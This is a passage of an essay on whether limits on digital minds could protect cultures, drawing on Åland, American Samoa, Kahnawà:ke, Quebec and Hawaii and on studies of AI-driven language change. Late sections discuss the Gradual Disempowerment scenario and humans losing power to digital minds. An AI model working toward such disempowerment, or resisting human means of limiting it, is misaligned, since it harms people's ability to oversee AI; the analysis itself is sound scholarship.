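An older version of the Åland rule was milder still. In 1921 the League of Nations, which had just decided that the islands should stay Finnish, let any legal resident buy land that was being sold to an outsider, with a local court setting the price if the parties disagreed (RURALIZATION, *D6.3 Quantitative analysis of land holdings and land market trends*). The seller still got a fair price. A village school could do the same with teaching posts, offering each one to local applicants at the going rate before hiring a digital teacher from abroad.

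Most European regions could not adopt Åland's present rule. In January 2024 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Bulgaria's requirement of five years' residence before buying farmland was an unjustified restriction on the free movement of capital, Agence Europe (2024) reported. Åland can require residence for as long because other countries agreed to an exception for the islands, which Finland negotiated when it joined the EU.

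American Samoa, a United States territory in the South Pacific, restricts land ownership by ancestry. Extended families hold about 90% of the land in common, according to Harootunian's *Colony in the Crosshairs* (2024). Anyone may buy freehold land, but there are only about one and a half square miles of it. The law forbids selling the rest to anyone who is less than half Samoan, and people of mixed ancestry have to meet further conditions.

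In the 1970s, Douglas Craddick, an American, and his Samoan wife Magdalene tried to register a deed to individually owned land in American Samoa. The registrar refused because Douglas was not Samoan, and the couple sued. In *Craddick v. Territorial Registrar* (1980), a majority of the territory's High Court agreed with them that the law behind the refusal discriminated by race and that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applied. But the judges upheld the law because the territory has only 76.2 square miles of land, and they thought Samoan custom, the *fa'a Samoa*, could not survive without that land.

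Justice Murphy did not necessarily disagree with that conclusion, but he dissented, complaining that the government had not presented "one iota of evidence" for it. In an earlier case about jury trials in the territory, a court had listened to Samoan leaders and other experts before deciding what the culture could withstand. Murphy wanted the court to do the same here, and thought it paternalistic for judges to say what Samoans needed without asking them.

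Harootunian believes a federal court would strike down the law today, because the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against racial preferences at Harvard requires measurable aims and an end date. He advises the territory to find a way to protect its land without mentioning race. He also points out that an unsympathetic judge might see little difference between this law and the one in Louisville, Kentucky, that kept Black families off majority-white blocks until 1917. Samoans could reply that they have seen Hawaiians lose their land, a danger that white people in Louisville did not face.

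The same fear explains why the territory's government opposed a lawsuit that would have given its people automatic US citizenship. A federal appeals court sided with the government in 2021, partly because it was uncertain how citizenship would affect the *fa'a Samoa*, according to The Independent's *American Samoa culture plays role in US citizenship ruling*. The three people who sued were from American Samoa but lived in Utah, and they wanted rights, such as voting for president, that their relatives at home were willing to forgo. McMeeking (2023) argues that no outcome of the litigation could have guaranteed the protection the territory wanted for its land laws.

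### Marriage and residence at Kahnawà:ke

The membership rules at Kahnawà:ke have divided the community. In 1981 the community declared a moratorium on mixed marriages, and its membership law later suspended or revoked the membership of anyone who married or moved in with a non-Indigenous person after that date. Kahsennenhawe Sky-Deer, then a council chief, said the rule began as a response to an injustice. Under Canadian law at the time, a non-Native woman who married a Mohawk man gained Indian status, while a Mohawk woman who married a non-Native man lost hers.

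Sixteen people took the Mohawk council to court in 2014. One of them, Elizabeth Curotte, had married a non-Indigenous man before the moratorium began. She testified that she had received an anonymous letter telling her to leave. A local fund approved her for $102,500 towards a new house, then withdrew the money because the council would not connect water and sewer pipes for someone who was not on its register.

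In 2018 Justice Thomas Davis of the Quebec Superior Court held that the marriage rules were discriminatory and unconstitutional (*“Mohawk Law” violates human rights*, The Eastern Door). He accepted that their purpose was to preserve Mohawk culture and identity. But none of the chiefs who testified could give objective evidence of how mixed marriages had affected the culture or the land, and he thought the rules rested on a stereotype about non-Native spouses. He suggested that the council give more weight to an applicant's commitment to the language and culture than to whom she had married.

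The grand chief answered that such matters "have no business in outside courts". This objection deserves more weight than it would from Denmark or France. Canada had spent a century deciding who counted as an Indian, and a Canadian judge was now correcting the Mohawks' attempt to decide for themselves. But the plaintiffs were Mohawks too. Waneek Horn-Miller, the lead plaintiff, also blamed the federal government, because she thought it had taught her people to see themselves this way.

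The community still controls who may live there and is refining its rules. Kahnawà:ke Legislative Services' *Final Record of Discussion* (2026) sets out amendments requiring anyone who is not a recognised Mohawk of Kahnawà:ke, but may qualify as an approved resident, to apply within 30 days of moving in. Those whose applications fail receive an eviction notice, and living there illegally carries a fine of $400 to $2,000. Applicants may have a lawyer and can challenge most decisions before a tribunal, then in the community's own court. The ten members who attended the June 2026 hearing agreed to every change.

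Some of the council's present worries have little to do with culture. It opposes a federal bill that would add thousands of people to Canada's register of status Indians, some of whom might want to live at Kahnawà:ke. In Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke's *Ratsénhaienhs Jeremiah Johnson reaffirms MCK opposition of Bill S-2 before Senate* (2026), Johnson, a council chief, says that housing, schools and clinics would be strained while federal funding stayed much the same. Ottawa could address that concern by increasing the funding.

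### Whether entry limits keep a language alive

Murphy and Davis complained, 38 years apart and about different peoples, that they had seen no evidence that keeping people out, or keeping them from owning land, had preserved anything. Their complaint does not show that the rules fail. The effect of an entry rule is very hard to isolate, because a people anxious enough to adopt one usually protects its language in other ways too.

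Quebec has the best figures. According to the Canadian census, about 81% of Quebeckers spoke mainly French at home in 1971 and about 83% in 2001. On a slightly stricter count, the share fell from 79.0% in 2016 to 77.5% in 2021, the latest census with published results on language. About four in five workers mainly used French at work in both 2016 and 2021. The home figures make French look weaker than it is, since an Algerian family that speaks Arabic at home and French everywhere else lowers the percentage without increasing the use of English. The number of people speaking mainly French at home rose a little between 2016 and 2021.

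Entry limits explain little of this history. In the late 1970s more than 100,000 English speakers left the province, which raised the French share without any rule about newcomers. Schooling had a larger effect. In 1971 only about 15% of pupils whose first language was neither French nor English went to French schools. A 1977 law known as Bill 101 required most immigrants' children to attend them, and by the mid-2010s the share was nearly 90%. Quebec gained a real say in choosing its immigrants only in 1978, so most of the first children to switch had parents whom Ottawa had admitted. Selection may well have helped later by bringing in parents who already spoke French. The recent cuts came after the 2021 census, so we need newer figures to tell whether they have any effect.

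Åland can be roughly compared with the Finnish mainland. Swedish speakers fell from about 11% of Finland's population in 1920 to 5.3% in 2015, the latter figure coming from World Autonomies, a website on self-governing regions. On the islands they are still about 85%. But Åland also has Swedish schools and a Swedish-only government, and even the Finnish state must write to its authorities in Swedish. Being separated from the mainland by sea also helps. Since the right of domicile never kept anyone from moving in, it can have protected the language only indirectly, by giving newcomers a reason to learn it and keeping land and shops in the hands of people who spoke it.

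Samoans still hold most of the land in American Samoa, so the law has achieved its immediate aim. But the population fell from about 55,500 in 2010 to 49,700 in 2020, mainly because islanders left for Hawaii and the mainland, which restrictions on outsiders cannot prevent.

For digital minds, the Quebec evidence favours rules about what newcomers do after they arrive. A government worried about its language could require digital tutors and officials to work in it, with much better reason to expect results than if it halved the number of tutors. The comparison is imperfect because Bill 101 worked on children, who went on to live their lives in French. A tutor that switched to French on command would pass the language on only if its pupils wanted to use it with each other.

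### A duty to preserve, and majorities that claim the same right

Most defenders of cultural limits say that it is permissible for a people to preserve its culture. Jeffers thinks it is also praiseworthy when people do this so that their group continues to exist, and that it can be obligatory when it is part of resistance to colonialism or racism.

Hawaii shows what such a duty might involve. American business owners overthrew the Hawaiian Kingdom in 1893, and three years later the new government made English the language of instruction in schools. A Hawaiian mother who still spoke Hawaiian to her children in 1920 was refusing to let that policy succeed. If she and everyone like her had stopped, the people who imposed it would have got what they wanted, in a sense with their victims' help. That gave her a reason for preserving Hawaiian which a contented Dane does not have for preserving Danish.

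A duty of this kind requires first that members of the culture speak its language and teach and practise its customs. It does not by itself entitle them to exclude others, and exclusion can even defeat the purpose. In 1921 Congress set aside land for people with at least 50% Hawaiian blood. Robin Puanani Danner, who advises an association of the homesteaders, told the Associated Press (*A lawsuit challenges Hawaii homestead leases*, 2026) that plantation owners had wanted to admit only full-blooded Hawaiians because they expected that eventually none would be left. "That was the white man's measurement," she said. A people that defines membership by blood shrinks as its members marry outsiders. A man with no Hawaiian ancestry is now challenging the 50% rule in federal court, while about 29,000 people wait for leases.

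In *The Cultural Defense of Nations* (2015), the Israeli legal scholar Liav Orgad argues that majorities, too, have a right to defend their culture. He criticises liberal states for violating liberal values to protect them, and tries to distinguish justified from unjustified attempts by majorities to defend what is essential to their culture. He wants states to welcome immigrants without fundamentally changing their heritage or sliding into extreme nationalism.

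The obvious objection to protecting a majority's culture is that majorities can already look after themselves. They win elections, choose the school syllabus, and have their holidays on the calendar. James Madison assumed this when he helped design the American constitution. In a review quoted in Mosaic's *Majorities Have Rights, Too* (2016), Anna Su credits Orgad with reversing that assumption. Orgad's case is most convincing where a majority is large only on its own territory. Estonia has fewer than a million and a half Estonians and Latvia fewer than a million and a half Latvians, and both countries border Russia, which has more than 140 million people and once ruled them.

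Elsewhere it is not always clear what the majority stands to lose. In Verfassungsblog's *Immigration, Majority Rights, and Welfare State Solidarity* (2016), the legal scholar David Abraham describes Orgad as turning readers' sympathy towards majority cultures that face a loss of "identity and dominance". Those are different losses, since English Christians who have to share the school calendar with Muslims lose some dominance but can still celebrate Easter. Jeffers's argument does not support keeping dominance, and the people he has in mind are usually resisting the dominance of others.

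A group can also be a minority in one setting and a majority in another. Quebec, a small French-speaking society in North America, passed Bill 101 to defend its culture. The Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke saw the law as one more case of an outside government telling them which language their children should learn in. In response, they founded their own high school, the Kahnawake Survival School, in 1978.

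### Humanity as a majority and as a small people

Humans today are like a very powerful majority, since they make AI systems, own them and can nearly always switch them off. No AI has colonised anyone, so humanity as a whole cannot appeal to the history Jeffers relies on. If some digital minds turned out to have interests, the comparison with colonialism would count against humans, who created these minds to work for them without pay.

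Humanity is already like the smallest peoples in one respect, though, because nobody outside it keeps up its ways of life, except perhaps the digital minds themselves. By contrast, if Åland switched to Finnish, Swedish would survive in Sweden, and if American Samoa lost its customs, many of them would survive in independent Samoa. A mistake that affected every human culture at once would therefore be much harder to repair than a mistake in one country.

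Humans might also lose their power if digital minds came to outnumber them or did most of the world's talking and writing. Humans could then end up asking for the kind of protection that the Ålanders got from the League of Nations. A people in that position needs limits but cannot always enforce them. The Hawaiian Kingdom was still independent in 1850, when it allowed foreigners to buy land, and by the 1890s foreigners owned most of the sugar plantations. The Americans who overthrew the monarchy came from a group of only a few thousand, but they succeeded because they had land and money and because American marines had come ashore.

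One lesson is that a people should act while it still can. But Madison Grant and Lothrop Stoddard made the same argument on behalf of a dominant group, and almost any majority can predict its own decline if it is free to choose the assumptions.

Humans could prepare for a loss of power without assuming it will happen. They could keep the legal and technical means to limit digital minds, for example by licensing large data centres, and specify in advance what would justify imposing limits. A parliament might decide to stop issuing new licences for digital teachers once humans taught fewer than half of all lessons. The Hawaiian case suggests monitoring ownership at least as closely as the number of newcomers. If the kingdom had kept foreigners from buying the plantations, it could have safely admitted many more foreigners.

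Talking about what "humans" own and control also obscures a large difference between peoples. A company in San Francisco can switch off its model, but a Welsh speaker in Bangor can't, and she has no more say over how the model writes Welsh than a Samoan has over a law passed in Washington. Many small peoples are already in the position that humanity as a whole might be in later, though in relation to the firms rather than the machines. Jeffers's argument could apply to them now, where those firms continue an older pattern of outsiders deciding what happens to their language.

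### A worldwide cap or a local refusal

It is much harder to say what a worldwide cap on digital minds would protect than to say what Quebec or Åland is protecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Cultural Heritage* (2018) lists as an open question whether there is a universal human heritage to which everyone has a claim. If there is, and it includes the cave paintings at Lascaux and the plays of Shakespeare, it would survive even if digital minds performed the plays a million times a day. This heritage would also not be a public culture in Miller's sense, because the people who inherit it do not share a language or govern themselves together.

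Defenders of a worldwide cap might argue that nearly every culture depends on humans bringing up children, and that too many digital minds might disrupt this everywhere. People in Lagos and Lima could share that concern even if they had little else in common. But a rule about childcare could address it without limiting digital minds that do unrelated work, such as accounting. The cap would also apply to peoples who wanted more digital minds, perhaps because they had too few teachers or too few speakers of their language.

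A local refusal is easier to justify. A community with its own culture could decline to have digital minds in its schools or its council, and outsiders would lose little. But this would be hard to enforce, because a teenager on Åland can talk to a system running in Virginia. Local refusals would work only if other governments made firms respect them, much as the EU's members agreed to respect Åland's right of domicile. The most defensible worldwide rule might therefore be a duty to honour local choices, without a global limit on the number of digital minds.

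A small-language community that has the chance may pursue new technology while keeping control of its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, and within ten days it had some 300 hours of labelled speech, enough to build a speech recogniser. It turned down an outside company's offer to pay for the data, and it wrote a licence meant to ensure that anyone who used the data did so for the benefit of Māori.

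Te Hiku wanted more software that could process Māori, but it restricted who could own and profit from Māori language technology. Its method resembles Åland's land rules more than Quebec's quotas, and it has a similar weakness, since a community can control only what it holds. Te Hiku's licence on its own recordings could not prevent OpenAI from training Whisper, a speech model released in 2022, partly on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the internet.

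A worldwide cap could easily leave such a community worse off. If governments licensed a fixed number of digital minds, firms would want to use most of the licences for English, Mandarin and Spanish, which have the most customers. A digital tutor for te reo Māori, in which about 214,000 people could hold an everyday conversation at New Zealand's 2023 census, would have to compete for a licence with an English tutor that had far more potential students. The cap would need to reserve places for small languages, and somebody would have to decide which communities were small enough to qualify.

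## Whether cultural change depends on how many digital minds exist

An immigrant affects a culture as one person among many, and it takes thousands of immigrants to change a city, but one AI model can talk with a large part of humanity. This makes it doubtful that halving the number of digital minds would halve the cultural change they cause, as advocates of a limit assume it would. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had more than a billion active users, CTV News reported. Earlier that year OpenAI said that it was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute for other companies' software. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word, so this is nearly two a minute for every person alive, although much of it is computer code or other text that nobody reads.

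All those people were using a few models from one company. A limit of ten digital minds worldwide could leave most of this influence in place, as long as the ten were popular. AI can also influence culture without being a digital mind. Most of the evidence that AI changes how people speak is about the ChatGPT of 2022 and its close successors, and hardly anyone thinks that the 2022 system had morally weighty interests. If a law capped digital minds but exempted AI systems that aren't minds, firms could sell those systems instead, and the culture might change just as much.

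### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", far more often than people do. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts, because people talking without a script have to think of the words themselves, while writers may paste them from a chatbot. In the latest version of the study, which runs to April 2026, they analysed 824,634 episodes that sounded unscripted, about 737,000 hours of talk. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined the records of other words that chatbots neither favour nor avoid, and whose use had followed the same path as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.

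Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than this estimate, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. The rise was about a third in education and business podcasts and 9% in a sample of podcasts of all kinds, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though only 13 rose clearly enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

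Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to study what happens within a single conversation, which podcasts cannot show. Each person played a game in which a chatbot described pictures and always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

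This effect is about as large as the one found when two people talk to each other. A chatbot therefore does not seem to influence people unusually strongly in a single conversation, but it has many more conversations than a human speaker does. Yakura and colleagues illustrated why this matters with a simulated social network in which only one speaker never gave up a favoured word. When that speaker was a hub connected to many others, the word spread much further than when the speaker was an ordinary member, and it reached people who had never talked to the hub.

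The later history of "delve" is also evidence against the idea that cultural change depends on the number of digital minds. Use of the word peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending about 35% below the expected level in the general sample, even though the numbers of AI systems and their users kept growing. Journalists and social media users had made the word notorious as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less. "Boast" and "meticulous", which attracted less mockery, stayed popular.

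Other studies find a similar but weaker pattern. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became moderately more common as a group, while their synonyms did not. But only five of the 20 words rose significantly, and two, "crucial" and "realm", significantly fell. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the change. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, listed the 20 words that a model most overused in each language and tracked them in written news. They became more common in 26 of the languages, and the average rise across all 34 was 15.1%. Comparison words fell by 4.5%. Verbs meaning "emphasise" were among the overused words in 24 languages. Some of the articles may be partly machine-written, so the figures don't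 show how far journalists have changed their own habits.

A Dane who now says "delve" instead of "look into" has lost very little. Such word changes matter mainly because they are easy to trace, and changes that are harder to trace might spread in the same way. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) cites research in which writing assistants moved the opinions people expressed towards the model's position.

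### Whether writing is becoming more alike

An experiment on writing, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), comes closer to what defenders of cultural limits fear. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half received suggestions from an OpenAI model as they typed. Software scored how similar the essays were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Psychologists would call this difference, 0.44 standard deviations, small to medium.

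Giving suggestions only to the Indians brought their essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided writing, about twice the effect of giving suggestions only to the Americans. The emails are the most informative result because they mentioned no food or festivals. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right about 83% of the time for unaided emails but only 60% for assisted ones, when chance would give 50%. Better grammar did not explain the change.

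The effect on content was less clear. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about it barely changed. Three Indians chose sushi with suggestions and none did without them, too few to prove much. The suggestions did change the descriptions. Indians writing about Diwali without suggestions mentioned the goddess they worshipped and how they honoured their cows, while those with suggestions tended to write about family gatherings, gifts and happiness.

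All of these suggestions came from one model. The essays would have been the same if a thousand separate systems had made those suggestions, but a single system with more information about Diwali might have led to different essays.

Observational evidence is less consistent. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a study by Liu of two political forums on Reddit, which had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release. The study's software rated longer comments as more similar regardless of content. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of the same length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared when they controlled for length. They found the same problem in 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network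 Stack Exchange, where two technical sites seemed to become more uniform only because people were writing longer answers.

Liu and Shu also retested a well-known experiment on short stories. Writers who had seen one idea from an AI still wrote stories more like each other's than unaided writers did. Random assignment helps rule out other explanations for a result like this. Agarwal and colleagues also assigned their participants at random, and they compared essays of similar length, so their result is more trustworthy than claims that whole websites have converged since 2022.

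Evidence from scientific writing is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a large conference on how people use computers, found that vocabulary became more varied, by 18.9% on one measure. But papers from 2021 to 2025 also shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than those from the previous decade. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes programs trained to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The guesses became less accurate over time, with the largest drop when neural machine translation spread. The further drop after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant. Ordinary translation software, which few people would consider a digital mind, may have done more than chatbots to remove traces of writers' native languages.

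### Small languages

A small language is easier to damage because there is so little of it online. Ten thousand bad articles would be hard to notice among the seven million in the English Wikipedia, but many other editions have fewer than ten thousand articles in total. When Kenneth Wehr, a German, took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought it could not survive otherwise, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also estimated that in the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine translation.

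The harm can grow with each new generation of translation programs. Suppose an enthusiast who does not speak Inuktitut uses a translation program to write a Wikipedia article about volcanoes. The program makes mistakes because it was trained on little Inuktitut. AI companies collect Wikipedia pages to train their next models, and for a small language those pages may be a large part of the text they can find. The next program then learns the mistakes as correct Inuktitut, and the next enthusiast publishes more of them. A learner who practices by reading Wikipedia may pick them up too.

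Nobody seems to have measured how fast this happens. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the effect of language models on Wikipedia at about 1% in certain categories. That estimate could be right for the articles it examined while the Inuktitut edition was in serious trouble, because a language with few editors has few people to catch errors.

A cap on digital minds would not have helped Greenlandic, because a few people with one translation program can fill a small encyclopedia. Wikipedia's editors have tried to control the output instead. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that after editors found swapped sources and unsourced sentences, they adopted new policies and restricted some contributors who were paid to translate with AI.

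AI has also helped small languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that built its own speech recogniser, says the system transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy. Learners can then search for a phrase in hours of recorded talk by elders who grew up with the language, which nobody would have had time to transcribe by hand. The station's staff speak Māori and can correct the errors, which probably explains more of the difference from Greenlandic than the software does. *From remembering to shaping* (2026), a study in which people designed heritage objects together in virtual reality, also favours local control. A specially adapted image model served the participants better than the general model it was based on, which the paper takes as support for training models on a particular community's knowledge. A community that wants such a model wants an additional AI system.

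### A culture that no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that culture could stop serving humans even if no AI system tried to seize power. They think of ideas, customs and values as competing to spread. Some spread because they are useful, as recipes are, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now both kinds have needed people to pass them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect who forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence on people as an imperfect guardrail.

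In their account, AI could weaken the guardrail by replacing people as both the makers of culture and its audience. AI systems already write songs and stories cheaply and can adapt them to each listener. They can offer more patience and affection than most people's friends have time for. As they also come to choose, summarise and pass on what others have made, works that are easy for AI to process will spread better. Human authors might then write for AI readers, much as video makers now tailor their work to recommendation algorithms.

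Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it. These texts became training data, and later models from other companies could fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Few people had wanted Sydney to survive, but machines could easily reproduce it. If machines could keep a creed like the Shakers' going in this way, it could survive even if it harmed or killed its human followers, or had none.

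Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better tools for making and sharing traditional art than ever but little influence over the states they live in. They say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to steer what happened next. Miller would probably be more concerned, because he thinks citizens have an interest in controlling how their culture changes even when the result is attractive. In the extreme outcome, people can neither understand the culture around them nor benefit from it.

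Culture's dependence on human carriers may never have protected people very well. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, which crippled the girls without destroying the communities that practiced it. The dependence has protected people better from customs that wipe out a whole society than from customs that make many of its members miserable. People may therefore have less to lose than the argument suggests, but losing the protection against the very worst customs would still be alarming.

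Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out society's reactions and includes only feedback that speeds the process up. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements, pass laws and fight each other, and any of these could slow the process or redirect it. He calls the scenario technologically deterministic, meaning that it treats technology as developing by its own logic and society as merely giving way. He also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause great upheaval before the AI arrives.

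The decline of "delve" and the resistance of Wikipedia editors both support Jedlička. People dropped the word after they learned to associate it with machines. But people can resist only what they notice, and 97% of the participants in Yakura and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and countries that resist replacing people will lose out to those that replace them, and that the winners will use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome is open, but he does not show that resistance would succeed.

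*Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on the share of a culture that machines make, select and consume. One company's model could account for far more of that share than ten million small systems, so limiting the number of digital minds would help only if it happened to reduce the share.

### What different measures would control

Governments that want to protect a culture from AI have several measures to choose from, and these act on quite different things.

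| Measure | What it would control | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on minds | How many systems run, however the law counts them | How many people each system talks to |
| Cap on output | How much machine-made work a platform accepts | Which works become popular, and private conversation |
| Labelling | Whether people know that a machine made something | What they absorb from it anyway |
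| Language quota in media | How much of the work is in the national language | Who or what made it |
| Support for human work | Whether people can afford to keep making things | Whether anybody pays attention |

The effect of a cap on digital minds depends almost entirely on how the law counts them. Suppose a billion people each talk to an assistant for ten minutes a day. Spread evenly over the day, that makes about seven million conversations at any moment. If each conversation counts as a mind, a cap of one million would stop most of them. If each model counts as a mind, a cap of ten may stop none. The cap on conversations would reduce AI's influence, but only because it would limit how much people could talk to AI.

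Platforms have already tried capping output. In 2023 Amazon limited self-published authors on its site to three new titles a day, which still allows one person to publish more than a thousand books a year. A tighter cap might achieve less than expected, because most machine-made work has hardly any audience. The music service Deezer said in November 2025 that more than a third of the songs it received each day were entirely machine-made, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. A cap that removed nine tenths of those songs could still miss the most popular one. If digital minds became citizens, a limit on how much they could publish would also be hard to reconcile with equal citizenship.

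Labels help people who want to avoid machine-made work but cannot recognise it. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of respondents could not tell machine-made songs from human ones. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. But labelled work can still influence people who read or listen to it anyway. The participants who said "mug" because a chatbot had said it apparently knew they were playing with a chatbot.

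A language quota is a good way to protect a language. French radio stations have had to play a minimum share of songs in French since the 1990s. But machines could write all of those songs, so a quota wouldn't help someone who values French songs because French people wrote them. Paying the songwriters would do more. In 2022 Ireland began giving 2,000 artists €325 a week, or about €34 million a year in total. Caplan would object to the taxes, but the scheme doesn't force anyone to listen to the artists or prevent digital minds from being created. However, a novelist with a secure income may still lose her readers.

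None of these measures changes the default output of the most popular systems, which mattered most in the experiments. OpenAI reduced its models' use of "delve" by changing the models, and a company with many Indian customers could improve its suggestions about Diwali. A law could require firms to test for such effects and publish the results. Letting a government dictate the suggestions would be more dangerous.

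More variety among systems might be safer than official control. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) proposes that one general assistant may lead many writers to similar ideas, while several specialised ones may show them more possibilities. The gain could be small, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) concludes from earlier research that sameness is a structural property of current models. If so, ten companies selling similar models would add little variety.

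### When numbers would matter

The number of digital minds matters wherever a society counts each member as one, most clearly in voting. The Quebec referendum that Miller mentions was so close that 60,000 digital citizens who all favoured independence could have reversed the result. A single system that talked to every voter might have reversed it too, but only if enough voters had taken its advice. If digital minds could vote, their number could decide which language schools used or whether shops closed on Sundays, which is why Miller's duty of equal citizenship supports limiting how many a state creates.

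If digital minds held two fifths of a country's teaching posts, children would grow up differently whether thousands of minds shared the posts or one mind held them all. A single mind might well be worse, since so many children would have the same teacher. A government worried about this should limit the share of posts that digital minds hold, and perhaps also how many posts one system may hold. Capping only the number of minds could push schools towards giving many posts to the same mind.

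People are also more likely to go along with a view when several others hold it. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people comparing the lengths of lines rarely gave an obviously wrong answer to agree with one other person, but they did so about a third of the time when three others had agreed on it. Villagers might similarly not mind if one digital neighbour found their midsummer bonfire childish, but feel embarrassed if forty did. However, one model running forty accounts on the village website can look like forty neighbours and have the same effect, so requiring such accounts to disclose their common source would work better than limiting the number of minds.

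Finally, digital minds might form communities. A lone digital mind in Iceland would have to talk mainly to Icelanders, but 50,000 of them could talk mainly to each other and develop their own jokes, holidays and way of speaking Icelandic. They would need to differ from one another, since 50,000 copies with identical tastes might have less of a culture than 50 people. Digital minds could also influence culture as an audience, even if none of them ever wrote a book. An Icelandic publisher with 3,000 human readers and 30,000 digital ones would soon start choosing books to suit the digital readers.

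## How fast newcomers can arrive and be absorbed

If 50,000 digital minds began work in Iceland in a single year, they would probably talk mostly to one another, because few Icelanders would have time to get to know them. If a thousand came each year for fifty years instead, most might befriend people already there. The economist Paul Collier built a model of human immigration around this difference in his 2013 book *Exodus*. Liberal nationalists such as Miller need a similar model, because several of their arguments support slower immigration better than they support a smaller total.

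### Collier's model

Collier's model concerns the diaspora, by which he means only those immigrants who mix mainly with people from their own background, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity essay explains. A Somali nurse in Leeds who spends her free time with other Somalis belongs to it. Her brother, who married into a Yorkshire family and plays for the village cricket team, is still an immigrant but no longer part of the diaspora.

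The diaspora grows when people arrive, and a larger diaspora brings more arrivals, because relatives who have already settled can pay for a ticket, offer a bed and say who is hiring. It shrinks through absorption, as its members come to live mainly in the wider society. If absorption falls behind arrivals, the diaspora grows and attracts still more people. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Collier writes that migration "would only cease to accelerate if the diaspora stopped growing".

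A simple equation shows how this works. It is an illustration, not Collier's own formula, and the numbers are invented.

next year's D = D + (b + mD) − aD

D is the number of people in the diaspora. Each year b people would come even if nobody from their country had come before, and the diaspora attracts another mD people. A fraction a of the diaspora leaves it each year through absorption. The diaspora settles at b/(a − m), but only if a is larger than m. The table starts from a diaspora of zero.

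| Yearly arrivals | Yearly absorption | Diaspora after 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 plus 2% of D | 5% of D | 261,000 | settles near 333,000 |
| 10,000 plus 6% of D | 5% of D | 645,000 | never settles |
| 10,000 plus 6% of D | 9% of D | 261,000 | settles near 333,000 |
| 20,000 by law | 5% of D | 369,000 | settles at 400,000 |

In the second row, the diaspora would still grow forever if a government halved b, though it would be half as large at any date. In the third row, the government speeds up absorption instead, perhaps with language classes. In the last row, it fixes the number of arrivals, so a larger diaspora makes the visa queue longer but doesn't let more people in, and the diaspora settles at a stable size however strong the attraction is. A limit on the rate of arrivals can therefore stop the diaspora from growing forever, without any cap on the total.

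The equation leaves out one effect in Collier's model. Dalibor Rohac, in a review of *Exodus*, explains that a large diaspora also slows absorption, presumably because people with many compatriots nearby have less need of anyone else. Suppose absorption starts at 5% a year and falls by one percentage point for every 500,000 people in the diaspora. With b at 10,000 and m at 2%, the diaspora settles at 500,000. But if a war abroad suddenly pushed it above a million, it would keep growing after the war had ended. A short surge could thus leave behind a separate community that would not have formed if the same number of people had come gradually.

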